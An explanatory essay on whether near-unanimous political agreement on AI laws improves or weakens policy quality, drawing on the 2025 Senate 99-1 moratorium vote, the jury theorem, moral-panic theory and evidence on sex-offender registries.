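# When near-unanimous political agreement on AI helps or harms policy quality

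## What near-unanimous agreement is and how to judge a law's quality

A measure has near-unanimous agreement when almost all legislators or states support it, across party or bloc lines. It may pass by a lopsided vote, or without a recorded vote because nobody asked for one. Several measures on artificial intelligence (AI) have passed this way, including the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the US Congress passed in 2025. The Act targets sexual images shared without the consent of the person shown, including images made with AI. No senator objected, and the House passed it 409 to 2.

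Most AI bills in the same Congress did not advance. Members had introduced dozens in both chambers by mid-September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Roll Call reported in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) that no safety bill seemed to have a critical mass of support. At the end of that month, News From The States, in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), expected at most one AI measure to pass before the November elections, a "relatively toothless" bill on consumers' electricity costs.

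The stalled bills dealt with matters at least as important. One would have set up a federal programme to test advanced models for risks such as loss of control, and another would have required a "kill switch" on the most powerful models. Both had a Republican and a Democratic sponsor. So neither an important subject nor bipartisan sponsorship is enough to get a bill passed, and part of the explanation is the kind of issue a bill raises.

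### Valence issues and position issues

The American political scientist Donald Stokes drew the useful distinction in *Spatial Models of Party Competition* (1963), which criticised a model Anthony Downs had published in 1957. In Downs's model, every voter and party has a place on a single left-right scale, voters prefer positions close to their own, and parties move along the scale to win votes. Stokes argued that American elections fit this model badly, partly because some issues have no range of positions for parties to move along.

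On a valence issue, almost everyone wants the same outcome, and politicians compete over who will deliver it. Corruption is the usual example, since no candidate campaigns in favour of it. Politicians take sides on position issues, where people want different outcomes.

AI-generated sexual images of children are a valence issue, because no party has voters who want more of them. Federal preemption of state AI laws, in which national law overrides state law on the same subject, is a position issue. Some legislators want a single light national rule so that companies do not have to follow fifty different ones. Others want states to be free to act, at least until Congress passes a strong law.

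Stokes's distinction between valence and position issues does not match the distinction between moral and economic issues. In a footnote, he discussed an older classification that separated class-related issues from all others, and noted that some of the others, including prohibition, would be position issues under his definitions. Americans argued about alcohol in moral language but wanted opposite outcomes.

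One topic can also raise both kinds of issue. Nearly everybody wants children to be safe when they talk to chatbots, but people disagree over whether the law should bar children from some chatbots, make companies check users' ages, or let parents sue.

### Moral panic

Critics of a law that passed quickly and with little dissent often call it the product of a moral panic. The term comes from the sociologist Stanley Cohen, whose *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972) examined Britain's alarm in the 1960s over disturbances at seaside towns involving two youth groups, the Mods and Rockers. *On the concept of moral panic* (Garland, 2008) reprints the passage in which Cohen described a condition, episode or group that people come to see as "a threat to societal values and interests". The mass media stereotype it, editors, bishops and politicians take moral positions, accredited experts offer diagnoses,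 and the authorities devise or fall back on a way of coping. The alarm then fades, but Cohen added that it sometimes leaves lasting changes in legal and social policy.

The standard checklist comes from the sociologists Goode and Ben-Yehuda, who gave five criteria:

1. Concern: people worry more than before about the conduct of some group.
2. Hostility: they grow more hostile to that group, the "folk devils".
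3. Consensus: they widely agree that the threat is real and serious.
4. Disproportionality: their concern goes beyond what a realistic appraisal of the threat would support.
5. Volatility: the alarm erupts suddenly and may subside just as fast.

A near-unanimous vote is evidence only for the third criterion. Legislators also agree about threats that are as large as they think, so the charge of panic depends mostly on whether their response is disproportionate, which has to be measured. Garland gives the example of London in 2007. After a run of teenage shootings, politicians spoke of a collapse of authority and the police commissioner asked for new powers, although police figures showed murders and gun crime falling.

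Measuring a problem can also show that a sceptic is wrong. The historian Philip Jenkins had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were overblown, and he set out to show the same about child pornography on the internet. He found instead that it was a substantial presence and that much of it was worse than most people can imagine. His 2001 book called for more public concern.

Some scholars doubt that anyone can measure whether a reaction is proportionate. Simon Watney, writing about AIDS in the 1980s, argued that a sociologist who finds a reaction excessive is only comparing it with his or her own picture of the world. Slačálek, in *Morální panika a její kritici*, likewise concludes that science cannot settle what a due proportion is. Garland argues more convincingly that researchers can study rates of conduct, material damage and even the size of a risk, while people will go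 on disagreeing about how much moral weight a harm deserves. *Grounding and Defending the Sociology of Moral Panic* also treats exaggeration as something researchers can examine empirically. With a new technology the difficulty is more practical, because legislators often act on a threat that has only begun, before anyone has counted victims, and no one can yet tell whether their response is disproportionate.

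A moral panic is a surge of public alarm about a threat to shared values that is out of proportion to the measured harm, though the harm may be real. Garland contrasts the British scare over satanic ritual abuse in the early 1990s, which seems to have been wholly delusional, with ordinary child abuse, which would have prompted new controls with or without hysterical reporting. He also thinks widely shared reactions have become rarer since Cohen wrote, because there are now more media outlets and counter-experts and the accused groups can answer back. Most moral disputes in the United States turn into culture wars between groups of comparable strength, so the few subjects on which nearly everyone still agrees stand out more.

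### How lopsided votes arise in the US Congress

Congress has several ways to pass a bill quickly. Each of them makes agreement look tidier than it may be.

Unanimous consent is the Senate's procedure for passing a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Party leaders' staff ask senators' offices in advance whether anyone objects, and silence counts as assent. When a bill passes this way, no senator was willing to stop it, but some may not have read it.

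The House's equivalent is suspension of the rules, which allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority. House leaders pick bills they expect to reach that majority. A member who likes a bill's aim but thinks one clause is badly drafted cannot offer a correction on the floor. Many such members vote for the whole text rather than go on record against, say, a ban on abusive images of children.

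Either chamber can also decide by voice vote, in which members call out "aye" or "no" and the presiding officer judges which side is louder. The record doesn't show how each member voted, but members who want a recorded vote can usually get one. Clinton and Lapinski (2008), in *Laws and Roll Calls in the U.S. Congress, 1891–1994*, explain that 44 House members can obtain a recorded vote, and that even one can force it by objecting that too few members are present. In the Senate, a recorded vote requires the support of one-fifth of those present, and at least 11 senators.

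Clinton and Lapinski compared every public law that Congress enacted over those 104 years with every recorded vote. Only 11.9% of the laws received a recorded vote of any kind in the House, 7.9% received one in the Senate, and 5.5% received one in both. Minor laws account for much of this, but nearly 24% of the 500 most notable laws also had no recorded vote in the House. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which gave American workers the right to organise in unions, passed the House without one.

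Members did not necessarily agree about all those laws. Clinton and Lapinski say they can tell little about this from their data, and they think the labour law was unlikely to have had overwhelming support. They point out that in the early 1930s the House recorded a vote of 383 to 3 on a home loan bill but recorded no vote on the Securities Act, so the lack of a recorded vote is a poor sign of how much opposition a bill had. They found recorded votes more common on notable laws and in the session just before an election, which fits their view that members use roll calls to advertise their positions.

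Broad support is common on recorded votes too. The political scientists James Curry and Frances Lee studied House votes on bills that became law between 1973 and 2014. On average, more than 60% of the minority party voted in favour, and more than 65% did so on landmark laws, according to LegBranch's *Congress May Be More Bipartisan Than You Think*. Minority support was, if anything, higher in the recent, more polarised Congresses. These figures leave out the many bills that died because the parties disagreed.

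Most American laws therefore pass quietly, and most of those name buildings, adjust programmes or settle local business. A much smaller group of measures raises harder questions. These address prominent subjects under heavy public attention, and nearly everyone comes to support them within a short time.

### Goal, means and text

Legislators who vote the same way may agree on the goal (the outcome they want), the means (the kind of rule meant to achieve it), or the text (the exact wording).

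Almost every legislator wants fewer sexual deepfakes, but agreeing on that goal doesn't settle how a law should pursue it. (A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording, made or altered by AI, that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not.) A legislature can make it a crime to share the images, let victims sue, order platforms to remove the images after a complaint, or put duties on the companies whose software makes them. Legislators also have to decide who counts as identifiable, whether satire and news reporting are exempt, how many hours a platform has to remove an image, and what happens to someone who files a false complaint.

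Most politicians can form a view on a law's goal after reading a headline. Judging its means takes some knowledge of how platforms and prosecutors work, and judging its text takes patient legal reading. Wide agreement on the goal is therefore very weak evidence that anyone examined the wording. Legislators with different goals can also agree on one text for different reasons, as they did in the Senate's largest AI vote of 2025.

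### The 99 to 1 vote of July 2025

In May 2025 the House put a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI into Donald Trump's tax and spending bill. To comply with the Senate's budget rules, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote it so that states that regulated AI would risk losing federal broadband money. The White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported the moratorium, a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

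Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and a critic of the big technology companies, tried to negotiate with Cruz to shorten the moratorium to five years. EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) dates news of their compromise to June 30. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* quotes Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, calling the compromise "Section 230 on steroids". (Section 230 is the 1996 provision that protects online platforms from liability for much of what their users post.) By the end of June 30 Blackburn had abandoned the deal. She joined Cantwell, the Maine Republican Susan Collins and the Massachusetts Democrat Ed Markey in an amendment to delete the moratorium (Route Fifty, *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium*, 2025).

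Senators adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1, during a 27-hour session of amendment votes. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium. Cruz accepted defeat and voted to delete his own plan, as Brodkin (2025) reported in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*.

The 99 senators who voted to strike the moratorium had different reasons. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell wanted to keep state consumer protection laws for now and work towards a national framework later. Blackburn spoke of parents and her work with state legislators. Cruz still favoured limits on the states but had lost. Other Republicans cared more about the rest of the bill. Some conservatives had been uncomfortable voting for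 it with the AI provision inside, and striking the provision removed a major sticking point, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The Senate then passed the bill 51 to 50, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. How many senators held each motive is unknown, since a roll call records only yes or no.

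The 99 senators agreed on a text, which was very easy to agree on because deleting a provision leaves the law as it was and requires no definitions. They did not agree on a goal, since some wanted strong AI rules and others wanted few, or on whether the states or the federal government should make the rules.

The dispute over preemption came back within months. In November 2025 Republican lawmakers were again looking for a bill to which they could attach language preempting state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The following June two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, released a draft bill that would block some state laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026,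 *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). It would also require large developers to publish frameworks on catastrophic risk. By September the preemption clause had made the bill unpopular with some AI-safety advocates and some Democrats.

Senators also struggled to agree. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent specified harms), a federal power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws. Cantwell, who had helped lead the amendment against the moratorium, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Tillis, who had voted alone to keep the moratorium, wanted regulation to begin with the industry's own rules. Cruz said the question was whether there would be bipartisan agreement.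 *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by September 29 and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

The November 2026 elections changed who will set the Senate's agenda, and Democrats began to debate how to regulate AI quickly in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). In a letter published by his office (2026), John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, complained that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and suggested a select committee on AI. Londono (2026) pointed out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill would still have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. On November 29, seventeen months after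 the vote, the privacy group EPIC was still arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. It had contested every federal move towards preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### Five tests of policy quality

The size of a majority doesn't measure a law's quality. From here on, policy quality means how well a law does on five tests.

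Clear and narrow wording is the first test because the other tests partly depend on it. People should be able to tell in advance what the law forbids, and it should cover the harmful conduct without also covering much lawful conduct. A ban on "misleading" AI images of politicians that didn't define the term would cover cartoons as well as fraudulent images.

The next test is whether the law survives in court. In the United States, challenges to laws about images or speech usually rely on the First Amendment, which protects free expression. A law passes this test once judges have upheld it, and remains untested until someone challenges it.

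Enforcement means that prosecutors bring cases, regulators issue orders or fines, and victims get the remedy the law offers. Enforcement figures can be hard to interpret, because an absence of cases may mean that the law deters people or that officials ignore it.

The fourth test is whether there is less of the harm than there would have been without the law, after accounting for side effects. For example, platforms may remove lawful material to be safe, or offenders may move to services that are harder to police. This test is the most important of the five and the hardest to apply. It requires a measurement from before the law and some comparison afterwards, and legislators in a hurry rarely arrange for either. The effect of a law only a year or two old often can't be judged well.

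Most laws have defects, so the last test is whether the legislature repairs them when courts, officials or victims point them out. This can be awkward on a valence issue, because an opponent can describe a vote to narrow a law against child abuse images as a vote for the images.

A law may do well on some of these tests and badly on others, so it is better to report the five results separately than to add them into one score. For example, a narrowly worded statute can survive court challenges but leave most of the harm untouched. A broad statute might sharply reduce the harm in its first year before a judge strikes it down.

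These tests leave out durability, meaning how long a law stays in force without repeal or major change. Political scientists study it, and it matters to anyone who has to plan around a law, but laws last for bad reasons as well as good ones. A law that nobody enforces gives nobody a reason to fight it, and a harmful one may stay on the books because legislators fear a vote that looks like siding with offenders. A sound law may also be short-lived by design, if it carries an expiry date or if legislators replace it once they have learned from it. Counting long life as a mark of quality would reward the neglect that the tests of enforcement and correction are meant to catch.

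## Why wide agreement might improve or damage a law

Political scientists have reasons to expect that a law with broad support will fare better after enactment, but also that legislators will examine it less carefully beforehand. Both effects can occur with the same law.

### How broad coalitions can help

After a law passes, legislators have to fund it, agencies have to write rules and hire staff, and American states often do part of the work. A party that voted against the law has reasons to obstruct all of this. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, passed without a Republican vote. In *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) count more than fifty votes to repeal it in the two Congresses from 2013 to 2016. Ragusa recounts in *Undoing Past Policies* that repeal failed in 2017, but Republicans cut the penalty for going without insurance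 to zero. When both parties have voted for a law, neither gains much by campaigning against it.

A law's expected stability also affects how people respond to it. The political scientists Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan argue in a project summary on the grants database Grantome that people who expect Congress to rescind or revise a law will not invest in complying with it. For example, a platform may do the minimum if it thinks a rule will be gone after the next election, but build proper compliance systems if it expects the rule to last.

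A law that passes with wide agreement may still not last. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed several big reforms after enactment. The House passed airline deregulation in 1978 by 363 to 8, and the reform stuck. The agency that had set fares closed, and airlines rebuilt their routes and fleets around the new rules, which soon made the change very hard to reverse. The Senate passed its first version of the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which traded lower rates for fewer tax breaks, by 97 to 3. Within a decade Congress had raised the top rate twice, and new breaks followed. Patashnik argues that a reform lasts when it changes the interests and institutions around it. The airline law did this and the tax law mostly did not, although both had passed with big cross-party majorities.

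Broad coalitions may also produce better text, because sponsors who need many votes have to make concessions and listen to people who know different things. A member from a rural district may see that a small sheriff's office cannot do what a bill requires. But this works only if members take part while the bill can still be changed, since a member who only votes yes at the end adds no information. *Congressional Bipartisanship Scores by Member and Issue Area, 1983–2024* (Dobson and Lollis, 2026) lists research findings that cross-party support helps bills get through committee and onto the floor, and that sponsors who attract it get more of their bills enacted. Cross-party support can help bad bills pass in the same way.

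The largest comparison of whole countries is Arend Lijphart's *Patterns of Democracy* (1999, revised in 2012), which classifies 36 democracies by how far they share power. In "majoritarian" democracies, such as Britain, a single party usually governs alone. "Consensus" democracies, such as Switzerland, rely on proportional elections and coalition cabinets. Lijphart found that the consensus democracies managed their economies at least as well as the majoritarian ones, did better on women's representation, welfare spending and environmental protection, and imprisoned fewer people.

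Lijphart's critics doubt that power-sharing caused the economic advantage of consensus democracies. Liam Anderson argued in 2001 that the advantage came from central bank independence and from corporatism, in which government, employers and unions bargain over wages, rather than from coalition cabinets. Many consensus democracies are also rich northern European countries with long welfare traditions. Lijphart's findings are also hard to apply to single laws, because he measured institutions that make rival parties bargain, and a bill that passes in a few days because nobody dares oppose it has skipped that bargaining.

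### Counting votes and counting judgments

The mathematical case for trusting large majorities goes back to the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem applies when a group votes on a question that has a right answer, each member is more likely than not to be right, and the members judge independently. The majority is then more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

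If 101 voters are each right 60% of the time, an average of 60.6 of them vote correctly. The standard deviation is about 4.9, so the number rarely falls below the 51 needed for a correct majority, and the majority is right about 98% of the time.

Now suppose that only three of the 101 voters study the question independently, each with a 60% chance of being right, and the rest copy them, forming blocs of 34, 34 and 33. The majority is right whenever at least two of the three are. The chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.432, for a total of about 65%. The other 98 voters add nothing to the majority's accuracy. If everybody copied a single person, the figure would be 60%.

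The copying voters also look far more united. They vote unanimously whenever the three cue-givers agree, which happens 28% of the time, and a unanimous vote is right in 77% of cases. A group of 101 independent voters would practically never be unanimous. If yes and no were equally likely to be right beforehand, the odds that the winning side is right would be more than 2,000 to 1 after a 60 to 41 vote by independent voters, but about 3 to 1 after a 101 to 0 vote by copiers.

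Donald Matthews and James Stimson showed in *Yeas and Nays* (1975) that U.S. representatives, who face far more votes than they can study, routinely follow trusted colleagues. This is sensible for each member, and it works well when those colleagues have read the bill and disagree often enough to catch one another's mistakes. But when committee leaders of both parties have endorsed the same draft, a vote of 400 to 2 may reflect the judgment of only a dozen people.

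The theorem also applies only to questions with a right answer, so it can bear on whether a rule would reduce a harm, but not on whether people should want the harm reduced. And if voters are more often wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If each of 101 independent voters has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Legislators who share a mistaken picture of a technology could be in that position.

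A rule that requires unanimity can add a further distortion. The game theorists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer pointed out in 1998 that a juror's vote to acquit changes the verdict only when everyone else has voted to convict. A juror may therefore conclude that the eleven others must have good reason to convict, and vote with them despite doubts. The Senate's unanimous consent procedure has the same structure. A senator with doubts about a clause knows that an objection matters only if 99 colleagues have let the bill through, and may decide that those colleagues know better, even though some of them may have reasoned the same way.

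### When unanimity is a warning

In the jury theorem, more agreement is always better evidence as long as voters are independent. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) calculates the effect of a small chance that something has gone wrong for everybody. Its main example is a police line-up, where witnesses try to pick the culprit from a row of people.

The researchers took their error rates from experiments with staged crimes. Witnesses failed to pick out the real culprit 48% of the time, so a guilty suspect has a 52% chance of being identified. When the culprit was absent, 80% of witnesses still chose someone. Spread across the six people in the line-up, that gives an innocent suspect a 13% chance of being picked. The researchers then assumed that 1% of line-ups are biased, for instance because only the suspect fits the description. In a biased line-up, every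 witness has a 90% chance of choosing the suspect, guilty or not. They also assumed that the suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent before any witness speaks.

One witness identifying the suspect raises the probability of guilt from 50% to 79%, and three unanimous witnesses raise it to 94%. The probability then falls as more witnesses agree, to 88% with five, 59% with ten and 52% with thirteen. It never reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree. Each witness fails to identify a guilty suspect nearly half the time, so thirteen identifications in a row would almost never happen in an unbiased line-up but could easily happen in a biased one. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

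Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law, recorded in the Talmud, that let a court of 23 judges convict a defendant with at least 13 votes but required it to acquit if all 23 voted to convict. In their model, which uses made-up but plausible figures for bias, a unanimous bench is much less reliable than a divided one.

A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, criticised the paper for containing no data on actual line-ups and suggested that its conclusion depended heavily on assumptions about independence. One reader added that witnesses may all react to one striking feature, such as hair colour, even if nobody has done anything wrong. Another disputed the paper's account of the Talmud, taking the passage to mean that a court should stay open to new evidence. Gunn and colleagues concede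 that judges talk to each other and that real bias comes in degrees. They also show that if a biased test still carries a little information, confidence falls and then rises again as results accumulate.

The lesson for legislatures doesn't depend on the exact numbers. An observation is evidence for a claim only if it would be less likely if the claim were false. If members would vote for a bill against child abuse images whether its definitions were good or bad, their votes are no evidence about the definitions. This kind of shared pressure is rare on most subjects but normal on valence issues, where a no vote is hard to explain to constituents however good the reason.

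### Why nobody looks for the faults

Opponents improve a bill by searching it for weaknesses, commissioning hostile legal opinions and asking who will pay. For *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, Mayhew and Yan (2025) read the debates on Prohibition, the constitutional ban on alcohol. They found that opponents mainly doubted that the government could enforce the ban. The opponents lost the vote, but they turned out to be right. When a bill has no opponents, someone else has to look for its problems without the usual reward.

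The political scientist Barbara Nelson treated child abuse as a valence issue in *Making an Issue of Child Abuse* (1984). In 1962 the paediatrician C. Henry Kempe and colleagues published an article on what they called the battered-child syndrome, and by 1967 every American state had a law on reporting suspected abuse. The agreement depended partly on what sponsors left out. Walter Mondale, the Minnesota Democrat who led the federal bill that became law in 1974, took care to present abuse as a problem in families of every income, since a bill about poverty would have divided the Senate. Sponsors also avoided the subject of ordinary physical punishment by parents. States could pass reporting laws at little expense, but reports then grew much faster than the services meant to deal with them.

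Politicians often keep agreement wide by choosing a version of the problem that has no contested causes. A law written for that version may be too narrow to solve the whole problem.

Public alarm can itself depend on people copying one another. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, calls this process an availability cascade. People judge how common a danger is by how easily they can recall examples, so a vivid story makes the danger seem more common, and those who hear it repeat it. Others, who know little about the danger, take the repetition as information. Still others have doubts but keep quiet to avoid looking callous, so listeners hear fewer doubts than exist. Kuran and Sunstein call activists, journalists or officials who set off such cascades on purpose "availability entrepreneurs".

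One of Kuran and Sunstein's cases is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside an old chemical dump. Its residents began a campaign in 1978 that helped bring about the 1980 federal law on cleaning up toxic waste. Kuran and Sunstein thought the evidence of harm to residents was weak, though others dispute this. A cascade can also spread a true belief. The dangers of lead paint and tobacco were real, and legislators acted only after publicity. So showing that alarm spread by repetition doesn't show that it was mistaken, just as a charge of moral panic fails unless the reaction was out of proportion to the harm. In a cascade, though, the number of worried people is a poor count of independent judgments, for the same reason as with the 101 voters.

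In *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), the American political scientist Murray Edelman observed that many regulatory laws made sweeping promises to the public but had little effect on the businesses they covered. He argued that a large, unorganised public wants reassurance, and a statute with a strong name provides it. The public then turns its attention elsewhere, while organised groups keep watching and bargain over the budgets, exemptions and enforcement that determine what the law does. Such a law can satisfy nearly everyone on the day it passes, which would help to explain why it had so few opponents.

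Criminologists use the term "crime control theater" for responses to crime that appear to control it but do not. Timothy Griffin and Monica Miller, writing in 2008, gave the example of the AMBER Alert, a public broadcast about an abducted child. Most abducted children who die are killed within hours, often before an alert could go out. Griffin's research on alerts found that the children recovered had mostly been taken by a parent or someone they knew and faced little apparent danger. Griffin and Miller objected that officials advertised the alerts as life-saving and that almost nobody asked for evidence, but they did not argue for abolishing them. The label carries a risk of its own, because it is easy to apply to any popular law before someone has measured the law's effects.

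### Sex-offender registries

American sex offender registries offer a fairer test of these ideas, because researchers have measured their effects. In July 1994 a neighbour with previous convictions murdered Megan Kanka, a seven-year-old girl in New Jersey. Her parents said they would have kept her away from him had they known his record, and New Jersey enacted a notification law about three months later. Congress had already told states to set up registries that summer, in an act named after Jacob Wetterling, a missing Minnesota boy. In 1996 it required states to release information to the public, in a bill that the House approved by 418 to 0.

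Legislators supported registration and notification for the same reason, to stop known offenders from attacking again, but the two work differently. Registration gives the police an offender's address and other details. Notification passes some of that information to neighbours, or to anyone with an internet connection.

The legal scholar J. J. Prescott and the economist Jonah Rockoff tested registration and notification separately in *Do Sex Offender Registration and Notification Laws Affect Criminal Behavior?* (2011). They used police records of reported sex offences from 15 states. Because the states had adopted the laws at different times, the researchers could compare the change in offences where a law had taken effect with the change where it had not. The records also included the relationship between victim and offender.

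They found that registration reduced reported offences by roughly 13% for a registry of average size. Offences fell against victims whom offenders knew, such as acquaintances and neighbours, but there was little sign of a fall in attacks on strangers. That fits the idea that police catch people sooner when they know who lives nearby.

Notification appeared to deter people who had not yet been convicted, presumably because they feared public exposure. But legislators had intended it to prevent repeat offences, and Prescott and Rockoff found signs that it raised reoffending among people already on the registry. A person who cannot find a job or a home because of a public listing has less to lose by offending again. The effect on registered offenders is harder to isolate than the overall change.

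However, the economist Amanda Agan used three data sets, including records of released prisoners, in *Sex Offender Registries: Fear without Function?* (2011) and found no convincing evidence that registries made people safer. Kristen Zgoba and colleagues studied 550 New Jersey offenders released before and after the state's law. They found no effect on reoffending and noted that the costs to counties had grown. All of these studies rely on crimes that were reported or led to an arrest, so they miss the many sex offences that never come to light.

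Police registration probably did prevent some crimes, so "theater" doesn't describe the results very well. The results don't support the confidence of 1996 either. No one could have known from the House's 418 votes whether registration or public warning would work better, and public warning, which legislators advertised most, has the weaker record.

Correction has been slow. In 2006, before Prescott and Rockoff's results were out, Congress expanded the registry system with the Adam Walsh Act, which passed without a recorded vote in either chamber. The act sorted offenders into tiers by their crime rather than by an assessment of their risk, and it extended registration to some juveniles. Many states declined to comply in full. Patty Wetterling, Jacob's mother, has publicly questioned how far registries have spread.

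California shows that a legislature can scale back a strict law, though doing so took seventy years. The state had required lifetime registration for almost every sex offence since 1947. In 2017 it passed a law that, from 2021, lets people convicted of lesser offences apply to leave the registry after ten or twenty years. Prosecutors and police officers supported the change because a register crowded with low-risk people was of little use to them. Their backing gave legislators an answer to the charge of being soft on offenders.

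### What the durability studies measured

Registries have now lasted three decades in every state, but that does not show whether consensus laws usually last. Researchers mostly study that question with event-history analysis, also known as survival analysis, a method from medical statistics. They record when Congress enacts each law and when the event of interest, such as repeal, occurs, then estimate how the chance of that event in any year depends on political conditions. They count laws still in force at the end of the study as having survived at least that long.

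Jordan Ragusa used this method in *The Lifecycle of Public Policy* (2010) to study repeals of landmark laws between 1951 and 2006. Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead then looked for repeals from 1877 to 2012, searching newspapers and reference works because no government publication lists them. They found 89 major repeals, an average of 1.3 per two-year Congress.

In *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*, Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) found that repeals come in bursts. Changes in the membership of Congress mattered, and tax laws and wartime laws were the most likely to be repealed. The strongest influences were partisan, with repeals most likely when the majority party was ideologically united and had just regained power after a long time out of it. For example, the Republicans of 1995 had spent decades as the minority in the House, and the model predicts that a one-standard-deviation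 rise in their unity would have increased the probability of repeal by 208%. Greater unity made no difference for a majority that had held both chambers throughout the previous ten years.

Their later book, *Congress in Reverse* (2020), adds three findings that Ragusa summarises. Repeals are most likely in the first ten years after enactment, and the chance then drops sharply. One-party control of the White House and both chambers makes repeal only slightly more likely. The wish to get rid of defective laws explains very few repeals, whatever legislators say about their motives.

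Ragusa gives several reasons why repeal is hard. The sponsors of a new law can adjust it and trade favours until they have enough votes, but a repeal offers only a choice between keeping the law and returning to the situation before it. People who benefit from a law organise to defend it. The party that passed it will also resist, because giving way would damage its reputation on the issue. Ragusa and Birkhead sorted 60 years of bills into types and found that repeals were less likely to pass either chamber than new laws, amendments, reauthorisations or spending bills.

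Research on changes short of repeal has found a different pattern. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) asked how long significant federal laws lasted before a later law amended them. They found that laws made by diverse coalitions were less durable than those made by strong, unified ones, which can entrench what they want. Laws passed under divided government, when the president's party doesn't control both chambers, were amended sooner, and disagreement between the House and the Senate when a law was enacted also mattered. Courts also played a part. In their project summary, Maltzman and Shipan describe activist judges using vague wording to change what a law does, and rivals commonly use vague wording to reach a deal without resolving their disagreement.

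Dobson and Lollis cite Maltzman and Shipan's article for the claim that legislators who work across party lines produce more durable laws, but Maltzman and Shipan report nearly the opposite. Readers may find the article cited for the same claim elsewhere.

In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked spending on federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003. Programmes ended and shrank more often than commonly assumed. They were most at risk when the sitting Congress differed in party make-up from the one that had created them. This fits Ragusa and Birkhead's account of parties undoing their rivals' work, though cutting a programme's budget is much easier than repealing a statute.

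### Why divided government is a poor stand-in for agreement

None of these studies sorted laws by vote margin. Divided government is a convenient substitute because researchers can identify it from election results, but laws can pass narrowly or overwhelmingly under either divided or unified government. Airline deregulation passed 363 to 8 when Democrats held the presidency and both chambers. The House voted 418 to 0 for sex-offender notification under a Democratic president and a Republican Congress. A researcher sorting by divided government would put these two laws in opposite groups, even though almost no one voted against either.

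The measure works less well because parties that control everything rarely pass laws alone, as Curry and Lee's counts of minority-party votes suggest. They also identified 254 priorities that majority parties set out to achieve between 1985 and 2016. Only ten, about 4%, became clear successes over the opposition of the minority party and its leaders, according to Maryland Today's *Majority Party Rules*.

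A yes-or-no measure of divided government is crude even as a description of who holds power, since a president may face one hostile chamber or two, with a narrow or wide majority in each. Baumgartner, Brouard and colleagues use four levels instead in *Divided Government, Legislative Productivity, and Policy Change in the US and France*. Dobson and Lollis measure cooperation more directly. For 147,669 bills from 1983 to 2024, they record which members of the other party co-sponsored the bill on the day it was introduced. Those members may have helped draft the bill, which a floor vote can't show. Matching these records to later amendments and repeals would be a better test of whether cooperation makes laws last.

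Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from what they measured. Ragusa and Birkhead counted major repeals, which are rare and partisan, while Maltzman and Shipan counted amendments, which are common and can strengthen a law as well as weaken it. A compromise between hostile parties may escape repeal because each side got something, but still be amended early because each side also wants the rest. Most of the laws in these studies were also bargains between people who disagreed. A bill on which hardly anyone disagrees could fare differently, even with the same vote totals.

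### Why a flawed consensus law may last

These findings suggest that a flawed law that passed almost unopposed may stay in force because no party wants to repeal it. This is an inference, since none of the researchers compared flawed consensus laws with sound ones. It rests on Ragusa and Birkhead's finding that repeals come mainly from parties attacking what their rivals did. When both parties passed a law, a new majority has no rival's achievement to attack, and few legislators repeal a law just because it works badly. After ten years the chance of repeal is small in any case. Voters also struggle to give credit or blame when most laws are bipartisan, Curry told Maryland Today. A party that voters don't blame for a bad law has less reason to fix it.

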